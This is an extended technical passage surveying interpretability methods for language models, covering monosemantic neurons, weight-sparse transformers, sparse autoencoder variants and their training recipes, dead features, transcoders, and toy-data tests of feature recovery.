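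Real neurons have graded activations, which strengthens the case for sharing a neuron among situations. With suitable output weights and constants, a neuron with activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four situations could bring the loss close to zero, whereas a neuron active only for A would leave it at 0.82.

The argument holds only if there are too few neurons for each situation to have its own. Otherwise, the loss would be zero and sharing would not reduce it. The argument also fails if A is too common. If A made up half of all cases and the others a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would give a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one shared by A and B. Most features of text are rare, so this exception probably matters little.

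Which neuron is best also depends on the loss function. Suppose the model instead has to output a 1 for the situation that is present and a 0 for each of the other three, and training minimises squared error. The best output for each neuron state is the average of the targets, which gives a loss of 1 − 1/k when k situations share that state. A neuron for A alone has an average loss of ¾ × ⅔ = ½, and a neuron shared by A and B has the same loss, ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. If errors on A count double and the outputs stay the same, the loss is still ½ for the neuron for A alone but rises to ⅝ for the shared one, so the monosemantic neuron has the lower loss.

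Language models train on cross-entropy, so clean solutions found under squared error, like those of Jermyn and colleagues, are weak evidence about them. This objection doesn't apply to a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of a finished model, because the dictionary can be trained on squared error. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Their example shows that letting features share a neuron can lower the loss, but how often it does so in a given model depends on the number of neurons, which a designer can change.

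### Wide layers and sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) comes close to a direct test. It describes a model with sparse activations and much wider layers, in which a rule called TopK keeps only the largest activations and sets the others to zero. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from the text that activated the neuron most, then used it to predict whether the neuron would be active or silent on each of 20 new examples. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 57% for neurons in an ordinary dense model and 50% for guessing. The score was also 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss.

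This result is hard to reconcile with rejecting sparse activations entirely, but it is consistent with the argument that there are too few neurons. The test was lenient because strong activations were more likely to be among the examples, so a neuron with one dominant meaning and several weak ones could still score well.

A different constraint is to make the weights sparse, so that most connections are permanently zero. Sparse activations limit how many neurons are active on any one token, but each neuron can still read the entire residual stream and may respond to citations on one token and Korean on another. An MLP neuron in model A has 128 input weights and 128 output weights. If nearly all of these had to be zero, the neuron could read and write only a few coordinates of the residual stream, and spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections. The choice of coordinates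 would also matter, which it normally doesn't, because rotating the axes would make many of the zero weights nonzero.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind at OpenAI on Python code, with ordinary cross-entropy loss. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Training determined which connections survived, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed theirs at random in advance. The models also had mildly sparse activations, with one in four non-zero. Making activations sparser improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability up to a point, then made it worse.

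To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of connected units, that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

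The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict errors the model would make on new inputs. The circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did make these errors, which is better evidence for the circuit than a plausible diagram. Dense models of similar ability made them too.

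The neurons are cleaner, but only some units in the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, for both training and use, than dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but worsened the loss. Making the model larger while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improved both, but they could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, lists both this size limit and the heavy compute requirement as unsolved.

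Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones. So they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. Each bridge works like a sparse dictionary whose entries are the sparse model's units, so this approach is close to the combined strategy of 2022.

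A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the model computes. The risk comes from the pruning step, which looks for any small set of units that does well on a narrow task while the rest are frozen, and such a set might do the task differently from the complete model. Gao and colleagues call freezing units at their average an imperfect test. The bracket prediction addresses this concern for only one circuit.

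In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual MLP weights without choosing tasks. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. For a weight to pass, restoring it only where the rule applied had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere could recover at most a quarter. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text, and the result had to hold reliably on new text.

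| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps here, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the better model still have no short rule that passes. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

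None of these models is fully monosemantic, so Bricken and colleagues' narrow claim still holds. Their broader pessimism looks too strong, since training on cross-entropy can produce much cleaner neurons if the layers are wide or the weights sparse. Whether clean neurons must reduce performance is also less clear than it seemed in 2022. The 2025 review *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and capacity rose together.

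### Classical dictionary learning

Dictionary learning on transformers predates Anthropic's work on superposition. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied it to BERT, a 12-layer language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. They assumed that each activation vector is a sum of a few dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients, plus a little noise. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, they learned a single dictionary for all layers.

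Their method, non-negative sparse coding, alternates between two steps. With the dictionary D held fixed, it finds the coefficients c for each activation vector x that minimise

½‖x − Dc‖² + λ Σ cᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. FISTA, a standard iterative algorithm, finds the coefficients in up to 1,000 steps. The method then holds them fixed and adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the error. Yun and colleagues gave frequent words such as "the" less weight so that they would not dominate.

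Many of the resulting directions were easy to interpret. One responded to every sense of the word "left" in the earliest layer, but by layer 4 its strongest activations were all for the verb, as in "he left". A simple classifier that used only this direction's coefficient could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to measurements converted in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fitted this description in layer 6, but 95.5% did in layer 10.

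The interpretations rested mostly on strong activations, the same weakness as in the SoLU study, though Yun and colleagues tested one direction, which they labelled "consecutive adjectives", on altered sentences. Its activation was 9.5 on a review that called some songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Replacing the adjectives with neutral ones such as "natural" and "smooth" reduced it to 6.2, while deleting three of the adjectives reduced it only to 7.8. If the direction simply detected runs of adjectives, deleting them should have reduced the activation more than replacing them. It may respond partly to the language of enthusiastic reviews.

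It is also unclear whether this dictionary could have dealt with superposition. Yun and colleagues write that it typically has more directions than the vector has dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe it as undercomplete, meaning it has fewer. An undercomplete dictionary can't list more features than dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods on their own models and reported significant overfitting. A dictionary overfits when it captures accidental patterns in its training vectors and then describes new vectors poorly. An overcomplete dictionary is especially prone to this because it can rebuild the same vector in many ways, and a small sample gives little basis for choosing among them.

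More data would help, but classical methods are slow because they solve a separate optimisation problem for every vector. Yun and colleagues processed about 40 million vectors in two days on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues eventually used 8 billion, which would have taken more than a year at that rate. Faster hardware would shorten this, so speed is only a practical objection.

Bricken and colleagues also worried that classical methods might be too strong. A solver that takes hundreds of steps over each vector might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot access. The dictionary would then describe structure that plays no part in the model's predictions. They had not observed this problem.

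This was one reason they turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes all the coefficients in a single pass, with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. They argued that an MLP layer works in much the same way and so should have similar power to recover features. The comparison is looser for models A and B, where the activations feed only into the linear unembedding and not into another MLP layer, so even an autoencoder could find structure that these two models can't use.

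## Sparse dictionary learning and how a sparse autoencoder does it

A dictionary method starts from a large collection of activation vectors and tries to write each one as a short sum. If x is one of these vectors, the aim is

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the activation of the corresponding learned feature. These feature activations can't be negative, and nearly all of them should be zero on any one token. The vector b accounts for whatever the activation vectors x have in common. The directions and b are the same for all text, while the feature activations change from token to token. In model A, x has 512 numbers, and the main dictionary, A/1, has 4,096 directions.

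The researcher knows neither the directions nor the activations in advance. Even if the directions were known, an overcomplete dictionary could reconstruct the same vector in many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the dictionary consists of

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and any two have a dot product of −1/2. They add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount doesn't change the result. For example, the point (2, 0) equals both 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃.

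The first description is sparser, with one active feature instead of three. Minimising the number of active features (the L0) would select it, but this count is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it stays constant under small changes and then jumps by a whole number. Its slope therefore doesn't show which way to change the activations. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. This sum is 2 for the first description and 5 for the second, and raising all three activations by t always adds 3t, so minimising the L1 penalty also selects 2d₁.

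The L1 penalty can also favor the wrong description. In the toy model's pentagon, when features 1 and 3 are active, it would favor feature 2 alone, because the activations would then sum to 0.618 instead of 2.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, which has one unit for each learned feature. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

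f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts b from the activation vector and takes a weighted sum of the result for each feature, using a row of the matrix E as the weights. It then adds a constant from c to each sum, usually to keep the feature off unless there is enough evidence for it, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The second line is the decoder. The columns of D are the directions d₁ to dₘ, so this line computes the sum that the method is meant to find. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction of x.

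Training adjusts E, c, D and b together to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is the L1 penalty. The coefficient λ sets how much error the autoencoder will accept in exchange for smaller activations. If λ is zero, nothing encourages sparsity. If it is too large, the cheapest solution is to leave every feature off.

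Halving every activation and doubling the length of every column of D halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the loss can fall without the activations becoming any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column at 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to the much larger model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, so that rescaling no longer changes the penalty.

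### What a one-step encoder cannot do

The obvious encoder for the triangle uses the dictionary directions as the rows of E. When x is d₁ alone, the three weighted sums are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. When x is d₁ + d₂, or (1/2, √3/2), the sums are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The encoder then identifies the right two features but gives each a value of 1/2 instead of 1, because the overlap of −1/2 between d₁ and d₂ lowers both sums by 1/2.

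A different row can correct this for d₁. The row (1, 1/√3) is at right angles to d₂, so it gives 1 for both d₁ and d₁ + d₂. But its dot product with d₃ is −1, so it gives 0 for d₁ + d₃, even though the first feature is present. The mirror-image row (1, −1/√3) correctly gives 1 for d₁ + d₃ but gives 0 for d₁ + d₂.

No other row solves the problem. Suppose that a row (u, v) with a constant c gives 1 in all three cases:

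- d₁: u + c = 1
- d₁ + d₂: u/2 + v√3/2 + c = 1
- d₁ + d₃: u/2 − v√3/2 + c = 1

Adding the last two equations gives u + 2c = 2, so c = 1 and u = v = 0. The encoder would then mark the first feature as present for every input. For a vector (p, q), the correct activation is the largest of p + q/√3, p − q/√3 and 0. A single encoder unit computes only one weighted sum before its ReLU, so it can't take the larger of two. An iterative solver can, because it can determine which features are present before computing their activations.

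The autoencoder keeps E separate from D because the best direction for detecting a feature depends on which other features might interfere, while the decoder needs the direction that the feature itself contributes. Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained autoencoders. Three features for different kinds of Base64 string had similar dictionary directions, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which helped to distinguish the features.

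Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, instead used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They expected the directions for detecting and representing a feature to be nearly the same, and sharing the weights halved the memory required. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on MLP activations, which Bricken and colleagues were decomposing.

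Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the encoder as a one-pass approximation to the Lasso, which finds the best activations for a fixed dictionary under an L1 penalty. As the dictionary directions overlap more, the Lasso solution becomes more sensitive to small changes in x, and a single linear step followed by a ReLU approximates it less accurately. Deeper encoders that imitate several steps of a solver exist, but Chaudhry and colleagues think they require too much computation for large language models.

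The overlaps in the triangle are extreme, so it is hard to judge from it how much this matters for model A. Most directions in a 512-dimensional space can be nearly perpendicular, but learned features form clusters, and features in the same cluster have large overlaps.

### Why the L1 penalty makes activations too small

The L1 penalty charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Take a feature with true intensity a that doesn't overlap with any other active feature. If the autoencoder gives it the activation f, the loss is

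(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

The best activation is therefore too small by λ/2, and a feature with intensity below λ/2 gets an activation of zero. With a = 1 and λ = 1, the activation is 1/2 even though a perfect reconstruction was available. This error is called shrinkage, and it can be worse when features overlap. For d₁ + d₂ in the triangle, the same calculation gives 1 − λ for each feature, which is twice the shrinkage, because the two directions partly cancel and shortening both adds less reconstruction error.

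Wright and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* that the shortfall becomes λn/2 if the loss averages the squared error over the n numbers in the vector instead of summing it. Bricken and colleagues averaged it. They report a λ of 0.004 for their largest dictionary, which with 512 neurons gives a shortfall of about 1. This would not be negligible, since a feature for Arabic script in A/1 is reliable at activations above about 5.

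In Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model, Wright and Sharkey found that reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors in every layer but the last. This figure overstates shrinkage somewhat, since even an unbiased reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original if it is imperfect. They also found that the correction a feature needed depended on its frequency as well as its intensity, whereas the simple formula predicts that frequency makes no difference.

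To remedy this, they trained a scaling factor for each feature afterwards, without a sparsity penalty and with the encoder frozen so that the same features stayed active. This reduced the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the increase in the language model's perplexity caused by replacing the original activations with the reconstructions. Retraining the decoder too raised these figures to 9% and 24%. When they retrained the encoder, far more features became active.

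### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

The ReLU encoder uses one number both to detect a feature and to measure its strength. In the pentagon, the bias that removes false readings of 0.309 also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.691. Setting every reading below 0.4 to zero and leaving the rest unchanged would instead give 1 for the active feature and 0 for its neighbours. Later designs all separate detection from measurement in some similar way.

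*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gated SAE, which computes two totals for each feature. The gate total determines whether the feature is active, and the magnitude total sets its activation if it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate total and still shrinks it, but the reconstruction uses only that total's sign. Because the on-or-off gate provides no useful gradient, the training loss also includes the error of a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate totals with a frozen copy of the decoder. The two totals use the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias, which keeps the number of extra parameters small.

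Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, simplified this to one total and one learned threshold θ per feature. The JumpReLU function returns the total unchanged if it is above θ and zero otherwise. They also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active features, the L0 count that is hard to minimise directly. On a single token, a small change in θ either leaves the loss unchanged or makes it jump. Averaged over many tokens, the loss changes smoothly, because raising θ slightly turns the feature off only on the few tokens where its total was just above the threshold. On each of those tokens, the penalty falls by λ and the reconstruction error usually rises. The training procedure estimates the net effect from tokens whose totals fall in a narrow window around θ, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss.

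A TopK SAE's encoder keeps the k largest totals on each token and sets the others to zero, with no sparsity penalty. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly, and it is the same for simple and complicated tokens. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest totals across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number of active features per token is fixed.

For a single feature of intensity a with no interference, the designs compare as follows.

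| Design | When the feature is active | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | a > λ/2 | a − λ/2 |
| Gated | a > λ/2 | a |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | a > √λ | a |
| TopK | a is among the k largest | a |

The JumpReLU condition follows from comparing the two options: leaving the feature out costs a² in squared error, and including it costs λ.

Correcting the intensities accounted for most of the gain from these designs in a toy experiment by Bal (2026). In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained dictionaries of 128 directions on a model that squeezed 32 features into eight dimensions, then refitted the intensities while keeping the choice of active features fixed. With about four features active at a time, this raised the L1 autoencoder's intensities by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap, but changed the TopK autoencoder's intensities by only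 0.05%.

The result was different on GELU-1L, a real one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took an ordinary L1 autoencoder, froze its directions and trained new scales and biases for the activations. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated version's improvement. They concluded that the gated version had also learned better encoder and decoder directions. Rescaling after training can't correct a direction that the penalty has distorted, which may also be why Wright and Sharkey's gains were modest.

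At many places in the larger models tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for the same effect on the model's predictions. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations better than gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. In a blind comparison, raters found no conclusive difference between gated and ordinary features. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens. These tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of a large JumpReLU dictionary. In early 2024, Anthropic tried a penalty that levels off for large activations. It improved both sparsity and reconstruction, often by a wide margin, but produced so many high-frequency features that the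 researchers set it aside.

### The training recipe of 2023

The dictionaries for models A and B use the original design with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. To collect training data, Bricken and colleagues ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and kept the MLP activation vectors from 250 tokens in each, about 10 billion in total. They shuffled the vectors so that each batch mixed many passages. They then trained the autoencoder for one million steps on batches of 8,192, using just over 8 billion vectors without repeating any. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

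The runs A/0 to A/5 are dictionaries of increasing size, with 512 features in A/0, 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5. These autoencoders are large compared with the MLP layer they describe. A/1 has about 4.2 million encoder and decoder weights, which is 32 times as many as the MLP layer has, and A/5 has about a thousand times as many as the MLP layer.

The encoder subtracts the vector b, and the decoder adds it back. b starts at the geometric median of the data, a central point that extreme vectors shift less than they shift the mean. With b subtracted, a feature represents a departure from a typical activation vector, and no feature has to be always active just to supply a constant offset. Without the subtraction, the autoencoder failed on toy problems whose data had such an offset.

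Rescaling the decoder columns after each step keeps them at length 1, but it interferes slightly with the Adam optimiser, because Adam bases its updates partly on past gradients, including the parts that rescaling cancels. Before applying each update, Bricken and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that would have changed a column's length, which gave a small but real reduction in the loss.

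Their most elaborate step deals with features that stop activating. If a feature's total is negative on every input, the ReLU outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so training no longer changes that feature. The L1 penalty makes this more likely because it always pushes activations down. Bricken and colleagues therefore restarted such features after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. They identified every feature that had not been active in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
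2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen vectors.
3. For each dead feature they drew one of these vectors, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with three times the loss of another was nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. They scaled the chosen vector to length 1 and made it the feature's new dictionary direction.
5. They pointed the feature's encoder row the same way, with only a fifth of the average length of the rows of live features, and set its constant in c to zero.
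6. They reset Adam's records for the weights they had changed.

A restarted feature at first responds weakly to inputs that the dictionary represents poorly. The encoder row's small norm limits how much the restart disturbs other features, although the loss still rose suddenly with each round of restarts. Restarting features this way worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights.

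Bricken and colleagues did not test each part of the recipe separately in controlled experiments, and they describe some of their evidence as anecdotal. They also found no single measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used reconstruction error, feature frequencies, toy models and their own inspection of features together.

### Features that almost never activate

Even with resampling, 168 of the 4,096 features in A/1 were dead, meaning they were active on none of 100 million test tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from further analysis, which left 3,636 features.

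Almost none of the features in the second group were interpretable. A large dictionary should contain features for very rare things, but when Bricken and colleagues plotted how often features activated, this group formed a cluster clearly separate from the other rare features. With longer training, more of them stopped activating altogether. The researchers suspected that these features came from the training process and did not reflect anything in the transformer.

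Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, looked at this group more closely in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens of activations from GELU-1L, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. He reproduced the main results, and six of the first eight ordinary features he examined seemed interpretable. The median cosine similarity between an ordinary feature's encoder row and its decoder column was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, which supports keeping the two separate.

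About 60% of his features, however, were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. This isn't directly comparable with the 7% in A/1, because his cut-off was a hundred times higher and he restarted features with random weights. He found that the rare features nearly all had the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions had almost nothing in common. Of their encoder rows, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average row, and on one input 95% of the rare features were active at once.

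A second autoencoder, trained with a different random seed, learned nearly the same shared encoder direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the transformer, but he couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced the encoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster of rare features formed around another one. Removing the rare features only reduced the share of the MLP layer's benefit that the reconstruction preserved from 92% to 91%.

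A commenter on the post suggested that these features were dying. A feature with no useful decoder direction only adds error and penalty when it is active, so training pushes it to be active as rarely as possible. The encoder direction that best achieves this depends on the data and is the same for every useless feature, while nothing pulls the decoder directions together. The process slows as the feature becomes less active, because its weights change only when it is active.

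Anthropic later identified what it believed was the shared direction. The rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the encoder subtracts b, such a neuron supplies nearly the same non-zero number on every token. If that number is −0.1, a weight of 5 on the neuron lowers the feature's total by 0.5 on almost every token, just as a more negative constant in c would. This gives the encoder a second way to turn a feature off. Different seeds give the same direction because these near-constant inputs come from the transformer and the data. There are several such neurons, so preventing the encoder from using one combination of them probably leaves others available.

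On this account, the rare features are failed features that the L1 penalty suppressed before they became useful, which fits Nanda's odd findings well. Their number reflects the training procedure more than the transformer, and a dictionary can have far fewer useful features than its nominal size. Templeton and colleagues counted about 2% of features as dead in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with one million features, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Their test used only ten million tokens, so some of these features may have been extremely rare rather than dead.

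### Variants in use in 2026

By 2026, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK had become the leading designs, and Chaudhry and colleagues describe them as the state of the art in efficiency. The ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty remains a common baseline. The Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, so the smaller ones have to learn general features that work without the rest of the larger dictionary.

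Dead features are still a problem, since a feature that is never among the top k receives no training signal. TopK autoencoders usually have an extra loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Chaudhry and colleagues propose a smoother penalty to avoid needing such fixes. It lowers the L1 penalty on features that are regularly active, which reduces shrinkage, and adds a small penalty on squared activations, which makes the best solution less sensitive to small changes in x.

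In a synthetic test with strongly overlapping directions, their method left about 41% of features dead, while TopK left more than 95% dead at typical sparsity levels. But they ran every method without the extra terms that revive dead features, so the comparison shows how much TopK depends on those terms, not how it performs in normal use. When the directions did not overlap, all the methods worked reasonably well.

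*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions the rule that activations can't be negative. It explores whether one feature with positive and negative activations could represent both a property and its opposite, instead of using a separate feature for each.

### Transcoders

A transcoder looks much like a sparse autoencoder but has a different task. An SAE takes in an activation vector and rebuilds the same vector. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what the layer outputs. In model A, it would read the 128 numbers that enter the MLP layer and predict the 128 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. If z is the layer's input and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, the loss is

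‖MLP(z) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

or the same error with one of the other sparsity rules.

An SAE feature in model A is a combination of neuron activations, each of which has already passed through its own ReLU, so no fixed list of weights on the residual stream determines when the feature is active. A transcoder feature has such a list because its encoder row is applied directly to the layer's input. One can therefore see from the weights which directions in the residual stream turn the feature on and which next tokens it makes more likely, without going through the 512 neurons.

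A transcoder gains this simplicity by replacing the layer's computation with its own. It might compute the right outputs differently from the layer, in which case its features would describe the transcoder's computation rather than the layer's. An SAE leaves the original computation in place and describes only the activations it produces.

One can also train an SAE on the MLP layer's output. Nanda favoured this after finishing his replication, because the 2,048 neurons of GELU-1L feed into only 512 dimensions of the residual stream. Three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activations therefore can't affect the model's predictions, but an SAE trained on the activations still uses capacity to reconstruct them. The same is true of model A, which has 512 neurons and 128 residual dimensions. An SAE trained on the output avoids this waste and has the same target as a transcoder. But its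 only input is the finished output, so its weights don't show how the layer computed it.

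## Recovering known features: tests on toy data and toy models

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder produces a dictionary from any set of vectors, even if they contain no features. To check the dictionary, researchers need data with known features. They can plant features by building artificial activation vectors from chosen directions, or compute features independently, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. A dictionary recovers a planted feature if one of its directions is nearly the same as the feature's direction.

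### Mean max cosine similarity

The most common measure of recovery is mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. For each of the G true directions w, one finds the learned direction d with the highest cosine similarity, and then averages these values:

MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dⱼ, wᵢ)

Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first true direction has an exact match, with a cosine similarity of 1. The best match for the second is (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The MMCS is therefore 0.9, which is high even though the learned direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes both features.

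The average also doesn't show how many features a dictionary has recovered. With ten true features, a dictionary that matches six exactly and has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the other four has an MMCS of 0.8. So does a dictionary with a similarity of 0.8 for all ten, which is an angle of 37 degrees and arguably recovers none of them. Two true features can share one best match, and learned features that match nothing don't lower the score. Random directions also score above zero. A set of 512 in 256 dimensions would score about 0.19 against 512 others, and 3,200 in 100 dimensions would score about 0.35. The whole distribution of best matches, or the share above a strict cut-off, is a safer measure.

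### The first trial

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the first trial, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in December 2022. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features and built each artificial activation vector from about five of them, with intensities between 0 and 1. Some features appeared more often than others. They then trained an autoencoder with 512 learned features, a ReLU and an L1 penalty on these vectors.

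The method recovered nearly all the planted directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the vectors well from the wrong directions. That did happen when the L1 penalty was too weak. Recovery worked for penalty coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still contained almost all the planted features. Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients. Sharkey later regretted dividing the penalty by the number of learned features, which made good settings harder to find.

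Nobody knows a real model's true features, so the Conjecture team could not compute the MMCS with them and looked for other signs of recovery. In the toy data, dead features appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The reconstruction error stayed nearly flat over the range of penalties that worked, then rose sharply. A dictionary of the right size also closely matched larger ones, presumably because two dictionaries are unlikely to match unless both have found the true features.

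These signs were much less clear in a real model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. Even a dictionary of 102,400 features had no dead features, and the MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. Random directions would score at most about 0.14, so the dictionaries did share something, but part of it could be just the average activation vector.

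The researchers took the lack of dead features as very weak evidence that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers made too much of it. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. The training runs had used about 15 million activation vectors, compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023.

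In early 2023 the same three researchers made the toy data harder and the language model smaller, as they reported in the slides *Minor sparse coding update*. The toy data now had eight times as many features as dimensions, up from twice as many. The new transformer still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions and each MLP layer had 64 neurons. The plots for toy and real data looked more alike than before, but it is hard to say why because both the toy data and the language model had changed.

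Sharkey and colleagues also described a random sample of 31 learned features from the tiny model. Many had simple descriptions, such as Greek letters or commas after numbers. The researchers marked six features as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic, and another feature responded to both the word "parking" and the token "Im".

Readers of the 2022 report had several objections to the synthetic data. It had only twice as many features as dimensions, so there was little interference to overcome. The feature directions were random, whereas a network learns its own arrangement, so one reader suggested training a toy model of superposition and decomposing its middle layer instead. Every feature had the same range of intensities, and there is no reason to expect this in a real network. The features also turned out not to be correlated in the usual sense. The procedure correlated their probabilities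 of being present, but given those probabilities, whether one feature was present did not depend on whether another was. To test for false positives, one reader proposed running the method on data with very few features, such as a dozen clusters of points, and checking whether it reported many.

Another group reproduced the toy result in June 2023 and released the code, and Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated it. The objections concern how far the result applies to real models.

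### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used transformers trained on lists of moves from chess or Othello. The models never saw a board, but earlier work had found that linear probes could read the position from their activations. The position is easy to compute from the moves, so the researchers could check the learned features against facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), and Othello has 128.

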